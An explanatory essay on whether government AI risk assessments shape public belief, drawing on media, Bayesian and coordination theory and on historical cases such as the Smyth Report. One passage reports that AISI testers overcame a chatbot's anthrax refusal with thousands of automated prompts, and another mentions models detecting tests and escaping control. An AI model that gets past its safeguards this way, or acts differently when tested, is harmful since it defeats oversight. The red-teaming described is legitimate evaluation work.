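# Do government assessments of AI risk shape what the public believes about AI?

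## What are official AI risk assessments, and what would it mean for them to shape public understanding?

An official assessment of AI risk is a published statement by a government, an international body, or experts appointed by either, about what AI systems can do or what harm they may cause. Many current assessments stem from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending agreed to back a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, and the United States has one too.

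Most of these documents concern general-purpose AI, meaning models, like those behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish their own accounts, chiefly in system cards, which report a developer's own tests of a model it is releasing. So public discussion has usually begun before an official assessment appears. How the assessment can affect that discussion depends partly on who wrote it, who requested it, who it is for, and whether the writers may tell anyone what to do. Official assessments fall into four kinds, which differ on these points.

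### Evidence syntheses

An evidence synthesis is a review of existing research that involves no new tests. The International AI Safety Report is the longest-running example. According to its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the nations at Bletchley agreed with the EU and the UN to support the project. The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025 under a British government publication number. The second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026.

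Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. He led more than 30 writers on the second edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed a draft. AISI and Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provided the secretariat. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. Governments asked for the report and a government office helps to run it, but according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any of them. Readers could fairly see it as either a government report or an independent one, and which they choose may affect how much they trust it.

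The UN General Assembly created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it has 40 members, no more than two of any nationality, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve in a personal capacity, do not cover military AI, and must produce a "non-prescriptive" report each year. UN officials do not review or approve the findings. The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports is weaker corroboration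 than it appears.

Both the safety report and the UN panel's work are explicitly intended for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues aim to help them with an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early could mean adopting a useless or harmful measure, and waiting for proof could allow the harm to occur. The UN panel offers its work to Member States. Australia's Department of Industry, introducing the safety report to Australians in *International AI safety report 2026*, also describes the report's purpose as informed policymaking.

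The public is a secondary audience for these assessments. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promises later assessments for "policymakers and the public", and the FAQ describes an intended audience well beyond scientists. The web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French. Most people will learn about either synthesis through the press, if at all.

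The rule against recommending policy also applies only to the writers. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Anyone who learned of the report from his speech heard the science together with a call to act.

### Model tests by state evaluators

A state evaluator is a government body that tests AI models itself. The largest one that publishes a lot is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

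The New York Times report in The Indian Express describes how four AISI testers asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. In April 2026, the institute tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public because it feared the model's skill at finding security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI has no regulatory power, relies on developers for access to their models, and keeps much of its research private.

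The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its tasks include acting as industry's main contact in government, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing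 Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

It does this on very little money. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Budget slides from NIST (2026) have $11.0 million, with a request to raise that to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, has the British body at almost six times the American one's funding, so the exact ratio is uncertain. (The £360 million that newspapers quote for AISI must cover several years, since the Associated Press ratio implies something like $80 million a year.)

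Whether people outside government can read the results matters more for public belief. According to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is a slight overstatement, because NIST is still taking comments on a draft CAISSI guide to evaluation, and the centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Either the halt came late in the month or it did not cover some models. Voters can learn about unpublished tests only through leaks or other organisations' documents, such as developers' system cards. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI in recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none credited to the American centre.

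Both bodies may give technical advice, and CAISSI helps to draft guidelines and voluntary standards. Neither can order a company to do anything.

### Warnings by security agencies

Security agencies can issue warnings on their own authority, without a summit or commission, and they do so mostly for the organisations they protect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered cyberattack on critical national infrastructure within two years, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The same report mentions a warning about frontier AI models from the Bank of England, which is not a security agency but writes in a similar way for the firms it supervises.

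These security warnings are short and include advice, although a phrase like "be prepared" recommends defences rather than laws. They also tend to rest on intelligence that the agency will not disclose, so sceptical readers often cannot check the sources, as they could with a synthesis, and have to rely on the agency's reputation.

### Advice to ministers, afterwards published

Some assessments begin as private correspondence. The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public the next day. The government lists the Prime Minister's Office, which received the letter, as its publisher.

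Advisers to a minister may recommend what they like, but the minister normally decides whether anyone else gets to read the advice. The public therefore sees a selected sample, in which advice that suits the minister's plans is probably over-represented. In the United States, Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to a White House statement that ABC News carried. If he releases it, it will also be advice that its recipient chose to publish.

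### What "public understanding" can mean

The table separates seven outcomes that could count as one of these documents shaping public understanding, and gives the sort of question a pollster might ask about each.

| Outcome | Meaning | How one might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the report | "Have you heard of the UN's scientific panel on AI?" |
| Factual belief | What a person takes to be true of AI systems | "Can some AI models tell when someone is testing them?" |
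| Risk perception | How likely and how serious a person thinks a harm is | "How likely is a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the next five years?" |
| Salience | How much the issue is on people's minds compared with others | "What is the most important issue facing the country?" |
| Policy preference | What a person wants government to do | "Should a new model need a licence before release?" |
| Common knowledge | Something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on | "How many of your fellow citizens do you think are worried about AI?" |
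| Shared picture of the future | A widely held, institutionally backed idea of the future a technology will bring (scholars say "sociotechnical imaginary") | No single question; researchers study speeches, strategies and news over years |

Awareness of an official assessment and familiarity with its findings can change separately, even in opposite directions. Someone who has never heard of the UN panel may repeat its findings after hearing them from a politician, while someone else may know the report's name but nothing in it. An assessment can also influence risk perception by reassuring people. In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether, though they were improving in relevant areas. A reader who had feared an imminent takeover might well have felt calmer after reading it.

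Accurate beliefs about AI can quickly go out of date. The same edition, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, reported that AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July the United Nations panel was citing a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubles every four to seven months. Someone who learned the February figure would soon have been wrong, despite relying on an official source.

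Common knowledge is the least familiar item in the table. Near the end of his launch remarks, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know." The sentence concerns what governments can later deny, more than whether they learned anything new. A report that everyone receives, and knows that others receive, is a public signal. It may change how people act even if it doesn't change their private opinions. For example, a legislator who already worried about AI now knows that her colleagues have had the same warning, and that they know she has.

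The last outcome is the slowest and the hardest to attribute to any one document. The American centre's successive names give some sense of it. "Safety", then "standards and innovation", then "super intelligence" each suggest a different future, regardless of what the staff are testing.

### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence comes from random assignment. A researcher might recruit 2,000 people, have a random half read a summary of an official report while the others read something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same questions. Chance alone decided who read what, so a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the reading. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question would meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

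The drawback is that the experiment is artificial. It measures how people respond when they read the text, usually within minutes, but not how many would ever have come across it otherwise. It is also a poor way to study common knowledge, because telling a scattered half of a sample something in private cannot make everyone aware that everyone else knows it.

A before-and-after comparison is closer to real life. The best version uses a survey that happens to be under way on publication day, so researchers can compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. This works only if nothing else relevant happened in between, and with AI something nearly always has. The week before the British letter was published, an attack that used AI tools knocked some services of the work and pensions ministry offline, and on the day of publication Anthropic announced a six-week delay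 to its latest model, as the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If British worry rose that week, the letter, the attack or the delay could have caused it.

Comparing countries can strip out some of these rival events. Suppose that worry about AI rises from 50% to 58% in Britain after a British report, and over the same weeks from 48% to 53% in Ireland, where the report got no attention. World news presumably moved both countries, so the estimate of the report's effect is the difference between the two changes:

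(58 − 50) − (53 − 48) = 3 points.

The figures are invented, and the method assumes that without the report, public opinion would have changed by the same amount in both countries. The method works best for national documents, because the UN panel's assessments go to all Member States at the same time, which leaves researchers without an obvious comparison country.

A single poll taken after a report meets none of these standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of American midterm voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That figure is striking evidence of salience, but the question combines AI with data centres, so the answers don't distinguish voters who had absorbed an official warning from those who were angry about their electricity bills. Asking separately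 about people who have heard of a report does not solve the problem, because people who follow news about AI may have been more worried to begin with. Cause can also run the other way, since governments commission and release assessments partly because the public is already anxious. On the day the letter came out, Burnham remarked on how fast AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July.

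It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from flat polls that a report had no effect, when it may have strongly affected the few people it reached. Suppose 5% of a population hears about a report and worry among those people rises by ten points. The national figure then rises by only half a point. To detect that change by comparing one poll before the report with one after, a pollster would need more than 75,000 respondents in each, where a thousand or two is normal.

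## How could an official report change what people believe?

Someone who reads in an official report that AI models can help to plan cyberattacks may simply believe it. This is the most obvious route from a report to public belief, and the one that theory describes most precisely. Few people read such reports, but a report can still affect what the rest think or do through journalists, politicians, other citizens and the institutions that plan around it. These routes depend on different conditions and fail in different ways.

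### Learning from the report

To learn from a report, a person has to come across a claim in it, understand the claim, and weigh it against what she thought before and what she thinks of the source. Bayes' rule describes how to do the weighing correctly. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a source would make a claim if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would make the claim if it were false. Suppose three readers, all of whom reason correctly, think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then AISI announces that it is. The first reader thinks AISI is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so her odds rise from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 9, which is a 50% chance. The second puts the ratio at 1.5, so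 his odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. The third expects AISI to give the warning whether or not the model is dangerous, so her ratio is 1 and she stays at 10%.

The reader who stays at 10% may suppose that an institute whose job is to look for dangers will always announce some, even if he doesn't think AISI is lying.

Selective publication can weaken the evidence in the same way, which matters when a minister chooses which advice to release. Suppose ten honest advisers assess a model independently, and each has a 90% chance of raising the alarm if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. Any one adviser's alarm is then nine times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. But if the minister publishes an alarming letter whenever he receives one, the public will almost certainly see one if the model is dangerous, and will see one 65% of the time if it is safe.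 The ratio falls from nine to about 1.5. A reader who knows how the letter was selected, and who previously saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, should raise that estimate only to about 15%.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) pointed out in *Argument content and argument source* that traditional theories of argument ignored the reliability of the source. The Bayesian approach includes it in the likelihood ratio. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways to do this. In one, a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and in effect flips a coin. Then a ratio of nine means the reader thought the source 80% likely to be reliable, and a ratio of 1.5 means she thought it 20% likely.

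In this model, the message also changes the reader's opinion of the source. The warning that moved the reader from 10% to 50% was unexpected, and unexpected claims come more often from coin-flippers than from reliable sources. She should therefore lower her estimate that AISI is reliable from 80% to 44%. If AISI then warns of an unrelated danger that she also puts at 10%, she should move only to about 22%. A body that keeps issuing surprising warnings will persuade people less and less, unless some of the warnings prove right in the meantime.

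Online experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that people adjust their belief in a claim to its source, and their trust in the source to the claim. Participants rated claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The sources were invented, though, and their claims were minor and not political.

The other model, by Olsson and Angere, allows for a source so bad that its claims are evidence of the opposite. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and a reader who puts it at one-half would respond to the warning by lowering their belief from 10% to about 5%. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) reports something like this for climate change, finding that a small number of American conservatives actively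 distrusted climate scientists and that information about the scientific consensus moved them away from it.

Many scholars explain such results by motivated reasoning, in which people reject evidence because they want to keep the belief they have. But Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the climate data are equally consistent with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about whom to trust. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better evidence of AISI's independence might win over readers who distrust it but won't persuade those who don't want to believe that AI is dangerous.

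People can update their beliefs without partisan bias and still end up wrong if the new information is false. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to think that scientists agree about climate change. An official report competes with any other information people find credible, including false information.

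### Getting onto the agenda

According to agenda-setting theory, news coverage has more influence on which issues people think about than on what they conclude. Researchers first tested this during the 1968 American presidential campaign by asking voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were and comparing their answers with the issues covered in the news. The two matched well. Later studies have mostly used polls that ask people to name the most important problem facing the country.

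A government report on AI would give journalists a reason to cover the subject, perhaps for several days. People who repeatedly saw AI in the news would tend to start naming it when pollsters asked which issues matter, though their estimate of the danger might not change. For example, a voter who has always put the chance of an AI disaster at 5%, but never thought about it at election time, might start asking candidates what they plan to do about it.

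A report can make people think about AI more before it changes how risky they believe AI is, and it may never change that belief. The added attention can also raise worries that the report didn't address. For example, a report on biological weapons may lead to a week of stories about AI, after which people worry more about their jobs because they associate AI with jobs. A pollster would then find more concern about AI, but that concern would have little to do with the report's findings.

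A report can easily get little news coverage, because editors have limited space. One that comes out in the same week as a war or a large cyberattack may get one short article. Even a widely covered report may miss much of the public, because people no longer share one set of news. Zhang (2021) notes that agenda-setting theory traditionally assumes a single agenda that passes from the media to the public. Online, the media and the public each have at least two agendas. What people tell a survey differs from what they post, and what an outlet puts on its website differs from what it puts on Twitter. A report might lead every newspaper's front page and hardly appear in the feeds of people under 30.

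Zhang also considers influence in both directions, which complicates the evidence as well as the theory. If journalists cover AI reports because their readers are already anxious, coverage and concern will rise together even if the coverage has no effect. Lists that match, like those from Chapel Hill, can't show whether the press influenced the public or the reverse. To determine that, a researcher needs the order of events, preferably week by week, or a reason for the coverage that is unrelated to public concern, such as a publication date that officials fixed a year in advance.

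### Following politicians

Most people won't read a long scientific report, but they know which politicians they like. If a prime minister cites AISI and calls for a new law, a supporter can adopt his conclusion without knowing what AISI tested, or even that it exists. This kind of signal is called an elite cue. The public is then following the politician rather than the report, which may only have given him an occasion to speak.

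Before an official report can change what people believe, a prominent politician has to take a position, voters have to hear about it, and they have to regard the politician as well informed and on their side. Voters who regard the politician as well informed but hostile may do the opposite of what he suggests. Druckman and McGrath point out that this can be quite sensible, because someone who overhears a knowledgeable speaker with contrary interests giving advice they know is meant for somebody else has reason to do the opposite. One experiment they discuss gave Republicans eight versions of a message in favour of government action on climate change. None of the versions raised support, and three lowered it.

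The American split over climate change is the standard example of people taking cues from political elites. Druckman and McGrath describe how Democrats endorsed more action between 2010 and 2014 while Republicans endorsed less, and how politicians are divided in a similar way. Both groups of voters had access to the same science. However, the match between politicians and voters could be partly due to politicians following their voters, or to Democratic and Republican voters getting their information from different places.

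Following politicians' cues is also hard to separate from learning, because a politician's endorsement is some evidence, and a voter who trusts that politician's judgement is right to give it some weight. The two differ in practice when politicians disagree with the report or ignore it. People who learn from reports would respond to a well-publicised one even if no politician mentioned it, while people who follow cues would not. People who follow cues would also respond to a politician who misquoted the report just as they would to one who quoted it accurately.

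When every party cites a report in the same way, cues can move the whole public together, which looks the same as learning. The effect of cues becomes visible when the parties disagree. In the United States, the parties' supporters already differ somewhat on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing work because of AI, against 32% of employed Republicans. It also saw potential rewards for whichever party could convince the public that it had the right approach, so the cues may not have settled yet. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down answers by party in two survey waves, from February and March and from June and July, which could serve as a baseline. If a gap on AI risk did not widen in the weeks between a report and politicians' speeches about it, but widened soon after they took opposite sides, that would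 be good evidence for elite cues.

### Knowing that others know

In all the cases so far, a person could have changed her mind alone. But sometimes what she does depends on what she expects other people to do. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) calls such situations coordination problems. Its example is a protest against a government that each person would join only if enough others did to make arrests unlikely. People can count on each other to turn up only if the plan is common knowledge, which takes more than everyone having heard about it.

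Chwe shows why with a smaller example. Two colleagues are riding home at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each would get off if the other did. Suppose both hear the shout but neither can see whether the other has heard. Both may stay on the bus, although both know about the invitation and would like to go. Even if one of them sees the other look up, she may stay on because she can't tell whether he saw her.

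Chwe argues that public ceremonies, rallies and large broadcasts exist partly to solve this problem, because they let each person in the audience know that others are watching too. He finds signs of this in advertising. Most of the products advertised during the Super Bowl, the American football final, are ones that people want more if others have them too. Companies that sell such products also tend to advertise on popular programmes, and they pay more per viewer to do so.

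An experiment in Mexico separates the two effects more directly. Chwe describes it in an essay that Farrell (2015) published as *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* The political scientist Eric Arias commissioned a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence for San Bartolomé Quialana, a small rural community in Oaxaca. Attitudes to violence against women changed significantly among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but not among those who heard it on a CD at home. Arias gave out the CDs in a part of the village where hills blocked the loudspeaker, so the comparison assumes that the two parts were otherwise alike. He also surveyed only 340 people. But if the result holds more widely, a warning that everyone reads in private could have much less effect than the same warning given at a televised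 press conference.

The people most likely to face a coordination problem over AI are those who would suffer for acting alone, such as a legislator who doesn't want to be the only member of her party calling for licences, or a civil servant whose colleagues might find his concern eccentric. If a report's public launch emboldened them, an opinion poll would show no change.

A report may fail to create common knowledge even if everybody hears its message. Chwe notes that common knowledge also depends on shared symbols, so that each person knows how the others understand the message. If half the audience take an AI warning as science and half as a sales pitch for the technology, people will know that everyone heard it without knowing what the others concluded. Common knowledge is also unnecessary for the many decisions about AI that involve no coordination. A patient deciding whether to believe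 a chatbot's medical advice, for example, doesn't need to know what her neighbours think of it.

#### How much weight a public report gets

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out mathematically what happens when people want both to be right and to stay close to everyone else. They wrote it for economics, with central banks in mind. Each person in the model chooses a number. She loses points the further it is from the truth, and the further it is from other people's choices. She has two pieces of information, both accurate on average but with some random error: a public signal, which everyone sees and knows that others see, and a private signal of her own. If everyone chooses as well as they can, each person's choice is

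choice = w × public signal + (1 − w) × private signal

where w, the weight on the public signal, is

w = α / (α + β(1 − r))

The symbols mean the following:

- α is the precision of the public signal, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. A higher α means a more accurate signal.
- β is the precision of each private signal, on the same scale.
- r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching each other as opposed to matching the truth.

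Suppose the two signals are equally accurate, so α = β = 1. If people care only about the truth, then r = 0 and w = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50, so each signal gets half the weight. If people care a lot about matching each other, say r = 0.8, then w = 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. People now give the public signal five-sixths of the weight, even though it is no more accurate than before.

On a danger scale from 0 to 100, a government report might put an AI system at 60 while an official's own experience suggests 20. Her best estimate is halfway between, at 40. But she also has to guess what others think. They have all seen the report's 60, and she expects their own experience to suggest 40 on average, since that is her best estimate. So she expects their estimates to average 50. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect the average to be 55, and the next step gives 57.5. Each further step brings her closer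 to 60, because the report is the only thing she knows everyone has seen. With r = 0.8, she acts as if the danger were about 53, though she still believes it is 40.

A report can also get more than half the weight when it is much less accurate than private information. If the public signal has a quarter of the precision of the private signal (α = 0.25, β = 1), its accuracy justifies a weight of 0.20, but people give it 0.56 when r = 0.8. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found that a wish to match others makes people more sensitive to public information in a wider class of models.

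*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, by Cornand and Heinemann, tested a version of the Morris and Shin game in a laboratory. On average, participants put more weight on the public signal, but not as much as the formula implies. People probably don't follow the guessing through as many layers as the formula assumes.

#### When public information does harm

Morris and Shin concluded that if people rely on public information more than its accuracy warrants, they magnify its mistakes, so more precise public information can sometimes leave their choices further from the truth on average. Some readers took this as an argument that officials should say less.

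Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but showed how rarely this happens in it. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if

α / β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one-half, meaning that people care more about matching each other than about the truth. It peaks at 1/8 when r = 0.75 and is 0.12 when r = 0.8. For the condition to hold, the public signal must be less than one-eighth as precise as a single person's private information. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on data and analysis than any private agent.

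Whether to publish at all is a separate choice, and it has to meet a stricter condition. A public signal leaves people better off than no signal only if its precision, α, is greater than (2r − 1) times the precision of private information, β. For r = 0.8, the signal must be more than 60% as precise as private information. Svensson pointed out that a signal as precise as private information always meets this condition. In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted his conclusions but noted that the threshold can be quite high when r is close to 1. For example, it is 90% when r = 0.95.

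Morris and colleagues also raised a problem that looks more serious for AI. The original model assumes that errors in public and private information are unrelated, but they may well be the same errors if a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold. In their example, a central bank combines two sources, one of which shares an error with the private signals. Its announcement is more accurate than if it had used only the other source, but it can still leave people worse off. Official assessments of AI, newspaper stories and private opinions all draw partly on what frontier developers say about their own models, so they could easily share the same errors.

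Applying this to AI is only an illustration, because nobody has measured α, β or r for public beliefs about AI, and most people don't choose a number on a scale. The model suggests that Svensson's reassurance would carry over to ordinary citizens, since a government report is probably more accurate than anything they can gather from using a chatbot. It may not carry over to frontier developers, who may know much more about their own AI systems than the government does. If a developer's staff began to defer to a mistaken report because everyone else had, useful knowledge would be lost.

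### A shared picture of the future

The slowest way a report could change beliefs is through institutions. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that are reflected in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects (Richter, 2026, *Negotiating the future of AI*, in a chapter written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer). In 2015 Jasanoff revised the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think advances in science and technology can bring about. The revised definition also covers visions promoted by companies, campaigners and researchers.

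Communication scholars call the angle from which a text presents an issue its "frame", and a newspaper can change its frame overnight. An imaginary involves more than a way of talking about an issue because, according to Richter, states or other powerful groups also put money, staff and infrastructure into bringing about a future or preventing it. Prevention matters here because a risk assessment mostly describes a future that nobody wants. The matching desirable future is one where governments have the danger under control.

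An official document can give institutional weight to one such picture of the future. Suppose a government report treats very capable AI as coming soon and as something states should test for danger. Ministers cite the report to justify a testing institute. The institute hires people, who write further reports in the same terms. Universities start courses for the jobs, companies set up teams to deal with the testers, and journalists learn whom to call. Ten years later, a citizen who has never heard of the first report may take it for granted that advanced AI is coming and that government should test it. A future in which the country decides not to build such systems, or finds that they matter little, seems less realistic because no office or budget is devoted to it.

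*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of national AI strategies that describes a "lock-in" effect, in which investments need returns and promises need to be kept. Oldenburg and Papyshev then compare three competing visions, or "imaginaries", of AI risk, each represented by one text: a warning of human extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute that concentrates on harms to marginalised communities. They argue that each vision can narrow the range of policies that seem possible. Their close reading of the three texts can bring out what each one assumes, but it can't show that the public has absorbed any of them.

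That gap is typical of the field. Richter and her co-authors say that the concept still lacks clarity, particularly about how imaginaries form and compete, and that researchers apply it in very different ways. The concept is also hard to test. Everyone in a country lives under the same institutions, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. The effects take years, during which the technology changes, and people may come to expect powerful AI because they have used it. The definition also risks circularity. If institutional support is part of what makes something an imaginary, then every imaginary has institutional support by definition.

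A fairer test would track what happens when a government endorses a view of AI's future and then drops it. The American testing centre's name changes make such a test possible. If official backing matters, the vocabulary of grant applications, school courses and company job titles should shift some time after each change, and more in the United States than elsewhere. If the vocabulary stays the same, or changes in every country at once, the official name probably had little effect.

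### What each route predicts

Several of these routes could explain a rise in public worry after a report. To tell them apart, it would help to know whose opinion changed, which opinion it was, and when. Reassuring reports are especially useful for this, because people who learn from one should worry less, while heavy coverage of it could still make AI more salient. The table lists the pattern to expect from each route and a result that would count against it.

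| Route | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Beliefs move towards the report's specific findings, most among people who trust its source and had not already expected it to say so | People who trust the source and people who don't change equally, or worry rises after a reassuring finding |
| Agenda-setting | More people name AI as an important issue while coverage is heavy, and fewer afterwards; views on the size of the risk change later or not at all | Heavy coverage leaves salience flat, or salience rises before the coverage does |
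| Elite cues | Little happens until politicians take a position; then their supporters follow, and a gap opens if the parties disagree | People who heard only about the report change as much as people who heard a politician cite it |
| Common knowledge | People raise their estimate of how many others are worried and act more openly, even if their own worry is unchanged; a public launch does more than private reading | The same text has the same effect whether or not readers know that others have seen it |
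| Shared picture of the future | No jump on publication day; over years, budgets, laws, courses and job titles take up the report's terms, and the public comes to take its future for granted | Futures that no government backed spread just as widely |

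## What did official reports on the atomic bomb, smoking, mad cow disease and climate change do to public belief?

Official reports on AI are too recent for anyone to have seen their slower effects. Older hazards have longer records, and pollsters asked the public the same question about some of them for decades. This section covers an official American history of the atomic bomb (1945), the US Surgeon General's report on smoking (1964), British reassurances about mad cow disease (up to 1996) and the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (from 1990). Other important events happened at the same time in each case, so the evidence is better for ruling out simple explanations than for proving one.

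### The atomic bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history of how it had built the bomb. Nearly everyone called it the Smyth Report, after Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chair of Princeton's physics department, who had written most of it early that year. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, knows of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon came out within days of its first use.

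The report had two purposes. Smyth wrote in his introduction, which *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) quotes, that responsibility for national policy "rests on its citizens", who could exercise it wisely only if they were informed. He didn't expect the average citizen to understand the bomb, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to others. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, wanted to use the report to show the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it what they could discuss. They could talk freely about anything in the report, but had to assume that everything else was still secret and covered by the Espionage Act.

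Under the security rules, Smyth could include only what was already known, what was fairly obvious, or what had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". The rules readily allowed basic nuclear physics but excluded much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were among the hardest parts of the work. Rebecca Press Schwartz argued in a 2008 dissertation, which Wellerstein discusses, that these rules and Smyth's own interests as a physicist led him to write mainly about physics and physicists, and that later histories copied this emphasis. At the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1944, the divisions defined by their physics had only about 20% of the staff, slightly more than administration.

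Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, sees the same emphasis in films like *Oppenheimer* and calls the report a misinformation campaign. The physicist von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, replied that the report's contents were accurate. A selection of true statements can still mislead, so the two views are closer than they look. The selection also may not have been intended to mislead. Wellerstein points out that physicists dominated the programme's leadership and sincerely saw nuclear fission as central to it. He rejects a theory that officials played down chemistry to keep people from associating the bomb with poison gas, because officials began to worry about that comparison only after Hiroshima, when Smyth's text was already final.

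Hardly anyone learned about the bomb by reading the Smyth report. Princeton University Press eventually sold about 127,000 copies, or one for every 1,100 Americans alive in 1945. Eberhart (1947), who reported on two large surveys from the summer of 1946, found that 98% of adults had heard of the bomb but that less than 1% had got most of their information about it from books. If the report shaped the popular story, it did so through journalists, teachers and historians, and through insiders who could legally discuss little beyond what it contained. In the same days, officials also released press statements and articles by William Laurence, a New York Times reporter whom the programme had hired, and encouraged newspapers to copy his articles. Nobody can say how much of the physicists' story came to the public from Smyth and how much from Laurence.

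Polls on the bomb are weak evidence of the report's effect. In late August 1945, Gallup found that 69% of Americans thought the bomb's development was a good thing, but Japan had just announced its surrender, and there was no earlier poll to compare with because the bomb had been secret. Gallup's figure was 55% in 1947, 59% in 1949 and 36% in 1998. Half a century of the arms race could account for most of that fall.

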